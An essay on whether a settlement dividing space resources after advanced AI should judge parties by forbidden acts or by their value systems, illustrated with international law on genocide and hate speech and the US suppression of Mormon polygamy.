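# Forbidden acts or excluded value systems: who may have a share of the future

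## Two ways to decide who gets a share of the future

If AI systems come to exceed the best human abilities in every field, people with rival values, and perhaps AI systems with values of their own, may have to divide the resources of space. A settlement is an agreement on who controls which resources after advanced AI, and under what rules. The parties to it hold different value systems, which are sets of aims and duties that a person, a group or an AI acts on, such as a religion, an ideology or a moral theory.

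Suppose one of the parties is a group whose members believe slavery is right but keep no slaves. The group gets a share if the others judge it by what it does, but may get nothing if they judge it by what it believes. Peremptory norms, the strictest rules of international law, forbid acts such as genocide and enslavement but not opinions. It is not obvious that a settlement could follow that model and admit every value system whose holders refrain from the forbidden acts. A division of the galaxies might also be very hard to revise later.

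### Why anyone expects a settlement

The expectation rests mostly on how wealthy people will be. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the people who then decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. With that much wealth, fighting for a larger share seems not worth the risk. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill credits the futurist Eric Drexler with the idea that most people who can count on some share should care much more about whether the abundance arrives at all than about getting a larger share.

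The parties would also want different things from their galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* uses the example of a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy and value simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as something that everybody values. Differences like these can make a division easier. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, a majority with ordinary tastes turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, takes every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought also expects that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so the parties would not need to trust one another.

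In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone", AIs that bargain with each other over conflicts between their values, and an auction for galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* describes the scenario's epilogue as combining tradable property in galaxies with a set of Universal Rights, and objects that whoever is rich when advanced AI arrives could stay rich forever. That objection is about the size of the shares, which is a separate question from who may hold one.

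Many people doubt that any of this will happen. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence to a lack of imagination. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia*, which divides the cosmos between value systems, thinks a war would end with one winner taking everything. But even a winner would have to decide whether to give anyone else a share.

### The two rules

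A conduct rule gives a share of the future to anyone who refrains from listed acts, whatever their values. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a short code that would require every inhabited star system to respect property rights and forbid it to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Within those limits, the inhabitants could govern themselves however they liked. If the code also banned enslavement, people who believe in slavery could still have a star, and the ban would affect them only if one of them tried to enslave someone.

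An exclusion rule denies a value system a share because of its content, regardless of what its holders have done. For example, a settlement that gave nothing to any group whose creed approves of slavery would be applying an exclusion rule. Taking a share away from a group because it has enslaved people is instead a penalty under a conduct rule.

The boundary between forbidding acts and excluding value systems is not entirely clear. A list of forbidden acts can include threats, preparations and incitement as well as the act itself, and the closer it comes to forbidding preaching, the more it resembles a judgment on the value system.

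### Reasons to judge conduct

Acts are easier to check than beliefs. An inspector can find and count the slaves on an estate and set them free. To establish what someone believes, the inspector has to rely on scripture, speeches and the person's own word, which is unreliable when a galaxy is at stake. Forethought points out that people already have strong reasons to conform to their society's moral views, because unusual views lose them approval and trading partners. An exclusion rule would give them far more to lose, so many would probably lie about their beliefs.

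This advantage shrinks when the acts happen inside computers. Forethought notes that machines running blissful minds would probably look about the same from space as machines running copies of one particular person. Machines running minds in agony presumably would too. So enforcing a conduct rule for digital minds requires an on-site inspector with the power to audit what the computers are doing.

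People who judge doctrines also have a poor record. MacAskill writes that every generation since Plato's *Republic* has felt confident about what a perfect society looks like, and has been wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. He expects present-day utopias to fare no better. Neutral judges are hard to find, too. A reader who replied to the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* brought up the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. Western powers that espoused their own ideology of freedom and rational order encouraged the killings and provided intelligence support.

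Judging by values also has no natural stopping point. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a thought experiment in which a team of programmers could take over the world and shape the future by their own values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised it, thinks they should give all of humanity a say. Carlsmith asks why they should stop at humans if they already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally. One answer is that the AIs have different values, so their influence would make the future worse by the programmers' standards. But the same is true of many humans, and applied consistently, this reasoning would lead the programmers to empower only themselves.

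A list of forbidden acts can be mistaken too. Forethought worries that a code that is too broad and too hard to revise would prevent moral progress, and that people would find ways around one that is too thin. But wrongly forbidding an act usually does less harm than wrongly excluding a value system, because the affected group loses only what that act was worth to it, not its entire share of the future.

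Many believers never act on their beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that even the most hateful beliefs "remain inert" without a willingness to use violence. It describes fanatical movements as a mixture of true believers, cynical opportunists and people who merely go along with the group, and it holds that many fanatics can reform. A rule that excluded people for their creed would exclude all of them, unless the judges could tell them apart.

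Rivals can also agree on a short list of forbidden acts more easily than on a creed. Forethought imagines two moral views that each rank the improvements they would make to the world. Both put curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty near the top, but they stop agreeing further down. A conduct rule needs agreement on only a few such obvious items. Two faiths can each promise not to burn the other's temples, even if they will never agree on which god deserves them. Carlsmith makes a related point about peace, arguing that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for coercion, the more they are asking for coercion or uniformity, and most likely both. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the list would not be neutral, because deciding which acts go on it means drawing on specific human values that some parties may not share.

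### Reasons to exclude some doctrines

Most of those arguments assume that someone can intervene when a forbidden act begins, or at least put things right afterwards. But punishment can't bring back the dead, and in space even punishment is uncertain. If one power conquers an inhabited galaxy, Forethought estimates, its neighbours may need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and they may prefer not to get involved. If a settled star is easier to defend than to attack, they may be unable to stop mass torture there even if they want to.

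Forethought proposes sending a superintelligent enforcer with every ship to prevent the act on the spot. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the enforcer would apply only the narrow code. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can build a trustworthy enforcer. If nobody can, the other parties can't prevent anything after the shares are handed out.

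Excluding a value system looks most reasonable when its adherents have announced in advance that they will commit a forbidden act. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, fanatical actors were responsible for about 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69% of the total, and fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities.

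These numbers are striking, but they come from studying atrocities and then identifying the creeds behind them. They don't show how many groups held a comparable creed and killed nobody, which is the figure needed for an exclusion rule. The third mark also describes a readiness to act more than a doctrine, so a finding about fanatics does not directly apply to everyone who shares their opinions.

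Another worry is what admitted groups would do with their shares. David Althaus, who has written at length about fanaticism, fears value disagreements so fixed that they leave "no room for change, trade, or compromise". A group with such fixed values might sign the settlement and then use its new wealth to undo it. The nightwatchman proposal would let voters add prohibitions to the code, but it leaves open who should vote. If voters could also remove prohibitions, the believers in slavery would have a say in whether enslavement stayed forbidden.

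A party can even profit from a terrible act without committing it, by threatening to do it unless another party who hates the act gives something up. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. A conduct rule can forbid threats, but Forethought is not sure that the parties would agree on a legal system that reliably prevents them, or that such a system would last.

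### What a doctrine requires, permits and wishes for

"Believes that slavery is right" could mean that a doctrine requires slavery, permits it, or wishes for it, and these call for different treatment. A required act is one that a doctrine commands its holders to do, as when a religion orders its priests to sacrifice a captive every spring. A permitted act is one that a doctrine allows but does not command, as when a legal code lets citizens own slaves but treats owning none as equally acceptable. A wished-for act is one that a doctrine's holders are glad to see done by anyone, as when followers of a creed rejoice at the torture of sinners.

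People whose doctrine merely permits a banned act can obey the ban without doing wrong by their own lights, but people whose doctrine commands it must choose between their share and their duty. Wishes are harder to deal with, because people who want the act done can obey the ban themselves and still have a reason to pay or persuade someone else to break it. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. Most are harmless, like a distaste for a neighbour's stamp collection, but some are not. Althaus warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a class that can include everyone outside the faith.

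Wishes of this kind are not rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of 1,084 people and counts those who met three conditions. They agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and they said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Excluding people with that wish would exclude about one in eight respondents in the first three countries. Presumably almost none of them have ever tortured anyone, but advanced AI might for the first time give them the means to act on the wish.

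### How much a ban leaves over

How much a group loses from a ban depends on what else it wants. Its remaining value is the fraction of what it could achieve with its share, measured by its own values, that it can still achieve without forbidden acts. If a religion's followers want temples, music, large families and one forbidden rite, and the rite accounts for 5% of the value they could achieve, their remaining value is 95%. A group that cares only about the rite has a remaining value of zero.

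Remaining value depends on how much the forbidden act matters to a value system, not just on whether that system requires or permits it. A solemn duty can be a small part of a religion, while a whole way of life can depend on something that is only permitted. Remaining value can also change with technology. Forethought expects human labour to lose its economic value after advanced AI, so people who want slaves for profit would give up almost nothing by forgoing them, though people who value mastery over other people for its own sake would still give up a great deal.

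By this measure, the two rules can have nearly the same effect. If a list of forbidden acts includes the only thing a group values, the group gets its galaxy but has no use for it, which from its point of view is hardly different from exclusion. Forethought warns of a milder version of this danger, in which a majority bans goods that it cares little about but that a minority values highly.

Eight cases test the two rules, ordered roughly from those where a conduct rule works to those where it fails. The first three are international law's ban on genocide, the United States' suppression of Mormon polygamy (a religious duty), and the Islamic State's revival of slavery. The next two, John Locke's exceptions to toleration and the party bans of Germany and Turkey, concern people whom others distrust for what they believe or plan. The last three are a fictional species whose highest good is a forbidden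 act, a law-abiding group that would fill the galaxies with paperclips, and proposed charters that would ban extreme suffering everywhere.

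## What the Genocide Convention and other peremptory norms forbid

States can agree to almost anything by treaty, including giving away a province or merging their armies, but a treaty to enslave a neighbouring people would have no legal force because the ban on slavery is a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of conclusions by the UN's expert body on international law, defines such a norm as a rule "from which no derogation is permitted" and which only a later norm of the same rank can change. States as a whole must accept that a rule has this status, but a single state can't escape the rule by objecting.

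An annex to the conclusions names eight peremptory norms. The Commission took them from its own earlier work and did not check them against its test, which requires that a very large and representative majority of states regard a rule as peremptory. Marco Vöhringer's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) called the list the "Achilles' heel" of the study when it was still a draft. The status of the ban on genocide is not in doubt, though. The International Court of Justice has called it "assuredly" peremptory.

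### The eight norms, one by one

The annex gives only the name of each norm. The table adds a rough explanation of each and an opinion someone could hold without breaching it.

| Norm in the annex | What breaches it | An opinion that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of aggression | A state attacks another with armed force | The neighbour's province is rightfully ours |
| Prohibition of genocide | Someone kills or harms members of a people in order to destroy it | The world would be better without that people |
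| Prohibition of crimes against humanity | Someone murders, enslaves or deports people as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians | Those civilians deserve no sympathy |
| Basic rules of international humanitarian law | An army targets civilians or kills its prisoners | The laws of war are foolish |
| Prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid | A state denies people equal rights because of their race | One race is superior to the others |
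| Prohibition of slavery | Someone treats a person as property | Slavery is just |
| Prohibition of torture | An official inflicts severe pain on a prisoner to get a confession | Criminals ought to suffer |
| Right of self-determination | A state stops a people from freely choosing its political status | The colony is unfit to govern itself |

The entry on racial discrimination comes closest to naming a belief system, since racism is a doctrine as well as a practice. But a state breaches this norm by what it does to people, for example by shutting them out of schools or taking away their right to vote. Self-determination is the only entry worded as a right, but the International Law Commission has also described it as an obligation of states to respect that right, so it too concerns conduct.

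The annex is not complete. At other times the Commission has described the bans on piracy and on massive pollution of the air or the seas as peremptory, and these are also bans on acts. The list is still not neutral between value systems. The Commission describes peremptory norms as protecting the "fundamental values of the international community", and a government that glorifies conquest has to give up more than one that doesn't, though such a government breaks the law only when it attacks someone.

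### Genocide and the intent to destroy a group

The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, shows in detail how a ban of this kind works. Article II lists five acts:

- killing members of a group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, such as starvation;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
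- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

Most of these acts can amount to genocide even if no one is killed. UN investigators found that the Islamic State had committed genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq, and based that finding on rape and enslavement as well as massacres.

The acts count as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". Lawyers call this special intent. Suppose a militia kills forty villagers to steal their cattle. That is mass murder, and it may be a crime against humanity if it is part of a wider attack on civilians. If the militia kills them as a step towards wiping out their ethnic group, it is genocide. The words "as such" mean that the killers are targeting the group itself and chose their victims because they belonged to it.

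Special intent concerns what a person is trying to achieve by an act, so requiring it does not punish belief, though it can look that way because the same killings become a different crime when the killers have a particular aim. Many ordinary crimes also depend on intent. Someone who takes a stranger's coat, for example, is a thief only if they mean to keep it. A person who wishes that a people would disappear, but does nothing about it, has committed no offence under the convention.

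The law also distinguishes intent to destroy a people from hatred of them. An official who set out to destroy a people just to win promotion would be guilty of genocide even without believing anything bad about them. The appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew this distinction in 2001 in the case of Goran Jelisić, noting that a person might commit genocide for money, political advantage or power.

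A ban that applied only once the killing had started would prevent very little, so Article III adds four further offences. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit genocide, and direct and public incitement is a call for others to commit it. Attempt covers people who try and fail, and complicity covers people who knowingly help, for example by supplying weapons. All four are acts, though conspiracy and incitement can consist entirely of words.

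### When hateful speech becomes incitement

The states that drafted the convention considered punishing people for spreading a genocidal ideology, but decided to punish speech only when it directly calls for genocide. The first draft, by experts working for the UN Secretary-General, would have punished all public propaganda that tended to promote genocide by its systematic and hateful character, or to make genocide seem necessary, legitimate or excusable. Later drafts dropped this, and a majority voted down Soviet attempts to restore a version of it. The United States proposed removing incitement from the list of offences, but its proposal lost by 27 votes to 16, with five abstentions. Many of the delegates who voted against it said that the convention couldn't prevent genocide unless it punished incitement even when no killing followed.

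Judges had to apply that distinction after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2007) is the appeal judgment in the Media case at the ICTR, the UN's criminal tribunal for Rwanda. The defendants were Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian who had helped found the radio station RTLM; Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer who had helped run the station and led an extremist party; and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the newspaper *Kangura*. The trial judges had convicted all three of genocide, incitement and other crimes.

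The appeal judges held that hate speech is incitement to genocide only if it directly calls for genocide. The call can be implicit, because courts judge the words by how the intended audience would understand them, given the language, the culture and the situation at the time. If the words are still ambiguous in that context, a court can't convict.

The judges applied this test to eleven RTLM broadcasts from the months before 6 April 1994, when attackers shot down the president's plane and the mass killing began. In one, the presenter said that "Tutsis and the RPF are the same" (the RPF was a Tutsi-led rebel army fighting the government). The judges held that this was not a call for genocide. In another, a presenter endorsed taking up "any weapon, spears, bows". Together with earlier broadcasts, this could have meant an attack on all Tutsi, but the judges thought the presenter might have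 meant only the rebels. A third broadcast named a supposed rebel and members of his family, and the judges said it was perhaps an implicit call to kill the children. Because a possible call was not enough for a conviction, they concluded that none of the eleven broadcasts was proven incitement.

After 6 April the broadcasts were much less ambiguous. In May, a presenter spoke of making the Tutsi disappear from the surface of the earth. In June, he spoke of exterminating the rebels because "they belong to one ethnic group". The appeal judges held that these broadcasts were incitement. They upheld Nahimana's conviction on that charge because he had authority over the station's staff and had failed to stop or punish them. They also found that some articles published in *Kangura* in 1994 had directly incited genocide. The trial judges had cleared another *Kangura* article, though, because it didn't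 call on readers to do anything, even though it was "brimming with ethnic hatred".

A defendant's opinions can be evidence of intent in a genocide trial, as they were in Barayagwiza's case. His conviction for genocide rested on his conduct at roadblocks, where he supervised militiamen and told them to stop and kill Tutsi. To establish that he had genocidal intent, the ICTR relied on slogans he had used at party meetings to call for the extermination of the Tutsi.

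The appeal judges also reversed the convictions for conspiracy to commit genocide, because campaigning together for a shared ideology did not prove that the three men had agreed to destroy the Tutsi. The judges thought the men might have worked together to promote Hutu supremacy, or even to spread hatred of the Tutsi, without such an agreement.

One part of the judgment fits less well with a strict separation of acts from opinions. Persecution is a crime against humanity, so a peremptory norm forbids it. The judges held that hate speech aimed at an ethnic group violates its members' right to dignity and can contribute to persecution. They upheld a conviction of Nahimana on this basis for the broadcasts after 6 April, which accompanied calls for violence and a campaign of killing. They did not decide whether hate speech that doesn't call for violence could ever be serious enough by itself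 to count as persecution.

This approach protects much dangerous speech. RTLM stirred up ethnic hatred for months before the genocide, and one Hutu woman testified that people had assaulted her several times after the station called her an accomplice of the rebels. The judges held that even calls for violence against her could not be incitement to genocide, because she was not a Tutsi. The station's broadcasts clearly met the test only after the killing had begun.

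### The freedom to hold a belief

Peremptory norms do not restrict beliefs, mostly because they do not mention them. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, protects beliefs explicitly. It distinguishes having a belief from manifesting it through worship, observance, practice or teaching.

The freedom to have a belief is absolute. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids any coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice, and states can't suspend this protection even in a national emergency. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1993 that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts or religion. It also said that a state violates the article if it tries to make people recant by using violence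 or prison, or by restricting their access to education, medical care or jobs.

A state may by law restrict the freedom to manifest a belief where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or the fundamental rights and freedoms of others. If members of a sect believe their god demands a human sacrifice every spring, the state can forbid the sacrifice and arrest anyone who prepares one. But it can't punish the members for this belief, or require them to renounce it before their children can go to school.

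An exclusion rule would be hard to reconcile with Article 18, because it would pressure people to reveal their beliefs and recant any that would exclude them. But Article 18 is a treaty provision, and the annex of peremptory norms does not list freedom of belief, so the ban on genocide is more secure in law than the freedom to approve of genocide in private.

### A treaty that outlaws the spreading of ideas

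Article 4 of the UN General Assembly's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) is the best evidence against the view that international law forbids only acts. States that join the convention condemn all propaganda and organisations based on theories of racial superiority. They must make it a crime to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, whether or not the speaker calls for violence. They must also ban organisations that promote and incite racial discrimination, and punish people for taking part in them.

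Article 4 goes well beyond the Genocide Convention. A lecturer who tells a peaceful audience that one race is naturally fit to rule the others has not incited anyone to genocide, but a state that followed Article 4 to the letter would prosecute the lecturer, because the offence depends entirely on the content of the ideas. When the General Assembly adopted the convention in 1965, it accepted a kind of prohibition that the drafters of the Genocide Convention had rejected 17 years earlier.

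Even so, Article 4 does not cover people who merely hold racist beliefs. It applies to those who spread racist ideas, take part in a racist organisation's activities, or finance such activities. The article also requires states to act with "due regard" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects free speech and association, and governments disagree about how much this phrase limits their duty.

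Several of them attached statements to their membership to limit their obligations. The most sweeping is in the United Nations' treaty record of the American ratification (1994). The United States accepted no obligation to restrict speech, expression or association that its own constitution and laws protect. This removes most of Article 4's force there, because American law generally protects racist speech unless it amounts to something like a threat or incitement to imminent violence.

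The United Nations' list of parties to the convention records milder statements by other governments. Austria declared that the measures must not jeopardise freedom of opinion or peaceful assembly. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda undertook to pass new laws only where they considered them necessary. Australia said that it could not yet treat everything in the article as an offence. For the time being, it would punish such behaviour only under its existing laws against acts such as riot, assault, criminal libel and conspiracy, though it intended to legislate further.

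Most of the 182 states on that list attached nothing of the kind, so Article 4 still has legal force. The committee that monitors the convention considers the article's duties mandatory and compatible with free speech. In 2013, however, it advised states to reserve criminal penalties for serious cases and to consider context, including the speaker's position and how widely the speech spread.

A duty can appear in a treaty with 182 parties and still not be a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission distinguishes between accepting a rule as law and accepting it as peremptory, and joining a treaty shows only the first. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, and they can often opt out of parts of it through reservations. No reservation can weaken a peremptory norm. The American reservation therefore does not affect the peremptory ban on racial discrimination, which would still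 bind the United States if it left the convention. But whether the United States must punish a racist lecture depends on which treaty duties it accepted.

The duty may not even bind states outside the treaty. In the Media case, the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation that the judges had allowed to submit a brief, argued that the treaty provisions on hate speech do not reflect customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. If that is right, the provisions can't be peremptory, because a peremptory norm must first be part of general international law.

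It is also unclear how much good the wider ban does. Rwanda joined the convention in 1975, so it had already been obliged for 18 years to punish the spreading of racial hatred when RTLM went on air, yet the station carried on broadcasting. Such bans may still be useful, since a government that enforced one might have silenced RTLM before April 1994. But both kinds of rule depend on someone willing to enforce them, and outlawing the ideas as well as the acts did not solve that problem.

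### No right to destroy the rights of others

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the day after the Genocide Convention. People sometimes cite the declaration's last article, Article 30, as a licence to exclude the intolerant. Under that article, nothing in the declaration gives any state, group or person a right to engage in any activity, or perform any act, "aimed at the destruction" of the rights it sets out. For example, a group that organises to abolish elections by force can't defend itself by appealing to freedom of assembly.

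The wording covers activities and acts, but "aimed at" also makes the group's goals relevant. On a broad reading, people whose aims are hostile to human rights lose the protection of those rights, while on a narrow reading they lose only the ability to use a right as a pretext for destroying the rights of others. Several European states have relied on similar reasoning to ban political parties.

The European Court of Human Rights chose the narrow reading in 1961, when it interpreted a closely related article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, without trial. The Irish government argued that he could not invoke the convention because he belonged to a group that aimed to destroy the rights in it. The court held that even someone working to destroy those rights keeps the right to liberty and a fair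 trial, although it found against Lawless on other grounds. Article 30 therefore creates no offence and gives little support to the idea that people with dangerous aims should lose all their rights.

### How far the law judges acts alone

The eight peremptory norms of international law forbid acts and not beliefs, as long as words can count as acts. This is less true of the treaties beneath them, because under Article 4 of the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, an idea's content is enough to justify punishing those who spread it. None of these rules punishes people for privately believing in slavery or genocide, but preaching that belief may be a crime in one country and legal in another.

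These rules also deal more with punishing wrongdoers than with deciding whom to admit. The United Nations Charter requires a new member to be "peace-loving" and, in the organisation's judgment, "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. Existing members therefore judge how an applicant will behave before it has broken any of the rules of membership. This is not a test of creed, since monarchies, theocracies and communist states have all passed it.

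Genocide is also an unusually easy case for a conduct rule. Hardly any religion or ideology today commands its followers to destroy a people, so followers of almost all of them can obey the ban and keep nearly everything they value. Belief and conduct are harder to separate when a rule bans something that a religion does command.

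## Mormon polygamy in the United States, a religious duty that was banned

In the nineteenth century, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon Church, taught its men to marry more than one wife. Its founder, Joseph Smith, reported a revelation from God about this, and members began taking plural wives in the early 1840s. Most Mormons later moved to Utah, a federal territory without the self-government of a state, and the church announced the doctrine publicly in 1852.

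When George Reynolds, a secretary in the office of the Mormon church's leaders, stood trial for bigamy in the 1870s, he proved that his church considered polygamy a duty for men, "circumstances permitting", and threatened those who refused with damnation. Chief Justice Morrison Waite set out this evidence in the Supreme Court's decision, *Reynolds v. United States* (1879).

Most Mormon men had only one wife. *Utah polygamy and the Manifesto*, from Mormon Stories, cites the church's estimate that 25% to 30% of the population lived in polygamous households by 1870. In 1885 church leaders said that polygamous men made up no more than 2% of the membership, but that total included women and children. Many men with one wife later lost the vote because they belonged to a church that taught polygamy.

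### Opinions and practices

In 1862 Congress made it a crime for anyone in a federal territory to marry a second person while the first spouse was alive. The penalty was a fine of up to $500 and up to five years in prison. The law was a conduct rule, since it applied to people of any religion, whatever their reason for marrying. Reynolds asked the trial judge to tell the jury to acquit him if he had married out of religious duty. The judge refused, the jury convicted him, and he appealed.

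The Supreme Court had to decide whether the First Amendment, which bars Congress from prohibiting the free exercise of religion, protected Reynolds. The Constitution does not define religion, so Waite looked at what the founders had said about it. Under Thomas Jefferson's Virginia statute for religious freedom, officials were to interfere only when "principles break out into overt acts against peace and good order". Jefferson later wrote that the powers of government "reach actions only, and not opinions". Waite concluded that Congress had no power over opinions but could punish acts that violated social duties.

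He also argued that the founders had counted polygamy among those acts. Virginia made bigamy punishable by death in 1788, less than three years after passing Jefferson's statute, and every state had punished polygamy in some way since.

Waite argued that the government could prevent a human sacrifice even if someone believed it was a necessary part of worship. It could also stop a widow who thought it her duty to burn herself on her husband's funeral pyre. If belief excused a crime, he reasoned, two men could do the same thing and only the unbeliever would go to prison, and every citizen could "become a law unto himself".

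These examples show that religious duty alone can't excuse an act. They don't show that polygamy is harmful enough to forbid, and Waite's evidence for that was weaker. He wrote that polygamy had always been "odious" to the peoples of northern and western Europe, and repeated a scholar's theory that it led to despotism. Human sacrifice kills someone, whereas a plural wife may have chosen her marriage and can leave it if the law lets her. Someone could therefore accept Waite's distinction between opinions and practices and still think that Congress should not have banned polygamy.

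### From punishing marriages to punishing membership

A ban on a type of marriage is hard to enforce when the couple, the clergy and the neighbours all approve of it. When an officer came to Reynolds's house to summon his second wife as a witness, Reynolds refused to say where she was. Congress responded with penalties that reached well beyond the people in these marriages.

The Edmunds Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1882, made it an offence for a man to live with more than one woman, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that a wedding had taken place. It also barred polygamists from voting and holding public office. These penalties were for conduct, but the Act also let either side in a polygamy trial challenge any juror who believed that polygamy was right, even if he had only one wife. This was arguably reasonable, because such a juror might refuse to convict. The Act gave voters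 more protection by forbidding Utah's new election board to turn anyone away for an opinion about polygamy.

Five years later, the Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887 required every male voter in Utah to swear that he would obey the laws against polygamy and not advise anyone else to break them. A Mormon with one wife could take this oath and keep his vote, since he did not have to disown his church. The Act took the vote from all women in Utah, whether or not they were Mormon or lived in polygamy. It also dissolved the church as a legal corporation and began the seizure of most of its property, but exempted places of worship, clergy houses and burial grounds.

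The neighbouring territory of Idaho stopped distinguishing between members and lawbreakers. Its test oath barred members of any organisation that taught or encouraged polygamy from voting or holding office. The historian Edward Leo Lyman, in *The Political Background of the Woodruff Manifesto* (1991), describes how Idaho's Mormons tried to show in court that they no longer preached or practised polygamy. The judge ruled that this made no difference until the whole church renounced the doctrine at a general conference. This was an exclusion rule, because a man with one wife who had never advised anyone to take a second still lost his vote over what his church taught.

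The Supreme Court upheld the oath in February 1890. In *Davis v. Beason*, Justice Stephen Field agreed that the government may not interfere with anyone's beliefs about God. But he argued that people who teach and advise a crime help others commit it, so the government may punish the teaching too. He then treated membership as teaching, and wrote that the law excluded only convicted criminals and people who "advocate a practical resistance to the laws".

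That last step is hard to defend, because a man may belong to a church for its ceremonies, his family or his hope of heaven without advocating everything it teaches. Idaho could have punished preachers who urged their congregations to break the law, and still let the other members vote.

The oath also rewarded dishonesty. Hundreds of Idaho Mormons took it, according to the historian Thomas Alexander's *The Odyssey of a Latter-day Prophet* (1991). Some left the church to vote, and many faced prosecution for perjury.

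In 1889, a federal judge in Utah stopped Mormon immigrants from becoming citizens. He relied partly on the church's teaching that the kingdom of God would eventually overthrow the United States and all other governments.

In May 1890 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *The Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints*, upheld the dissolution of the church's corporation and the seizure of its property, which the government had valued at about $3 million. Justice Joseph Bradley compared polygamy to widow burning and to the murders committed by the Thugs of India, and argued that the church would use the money to promote a crime. Chief Justice Melville Fuller, writing for the three dissenters, said Congress could stamp out polygamy with criminal laws but could not confiscate property just because its owners might have committed crimes. Field, who had upheld Idaho's oath a few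 months earlier, joined the dissent.

By then, Congress was considering two bills that would extend Idaho's exclusion across the country. Frank Cannon, a Mormon newspaper editor, told a Senate committee that earlier laws had punished his parents for an act, but that this bill "proposed to punish us for a thought".

### How the church gave up a commandment

On 24 September 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, promised to obey the laws against plural marriage and advised members to do the same. His statement, *Official Declaration 1*, is usually called the Manifesto. A general conference of the church accepted it two weeks later. George Reynolds, whose conviction had settled the law in 1879, later testified that he had helped to write it.

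In the Manifesto, Woodruff gave up the practice of polygamy without disowning the belief in it. Utah's governor complained that Woodruff had not said polygamy was wrong. The church's newspaper replied that his statement was about practice, not faith, and that governments had power only over practices. Waite had drawn the same distinction, and under a rule that covers only conduct, the newspaper was right.

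A church can't easily repeal something it believes God has commanded. Woodruff argued that God does not require people to do what they cannot do. His counsellor George Q. Cannon, Frank's father, cited a precedent. When a mob in Missouri stopped early Mormons from building a temple that God had commanded, a revelation to Joseph Smith released them from the task. Mormons also believed that God continued to guide the church through its president, and Woodruff said that God had told him what to write. A religion that recognised no new revelations would have found it harder to change such a rule.

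### Whether the ban or the penalties changed the church

The ban on practicing polygamy long had little effect on the church's official position. When Woodruff gave way, the ban had been law for 28 years, and the Supreme Court had upheld it 11 years earlier. In 1887 the church's apostles, its most senior leaders after the president, refused to let Mormon defendants promise to obey the law, although this wrecked Utah's best chance so far of statehood. The next year, federal officials urged Woodruff to save the church's property by renouncing polygamy. Alexander reports that Woodruff said he would see the whole nation damned first.

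Historians give more weight to the later penalties, but they disagree about which mattered most. Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)* (1994), calls *Davis v. Beason* the most crucial development because it encouraged Congress to take the vote from Mormons everywhere. James Blaine, the secretary of state, helped delay the bills that would do this, but warned that the church would have to change its marriage practices. Frank Cannon then told senators privately that a concession was coming.

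On 30 June 1890, almost three months before the Manifesto, the church's leaders quietly banned new plural marriages in the United States. Around this time Joseph F. Smith, Woodruff's other counsellor, wrote of defending "the rights of our 'monog' brethren", meaning members with one wife. The lobbyist who had drafted the bills later called the threat they posed "the last straw".

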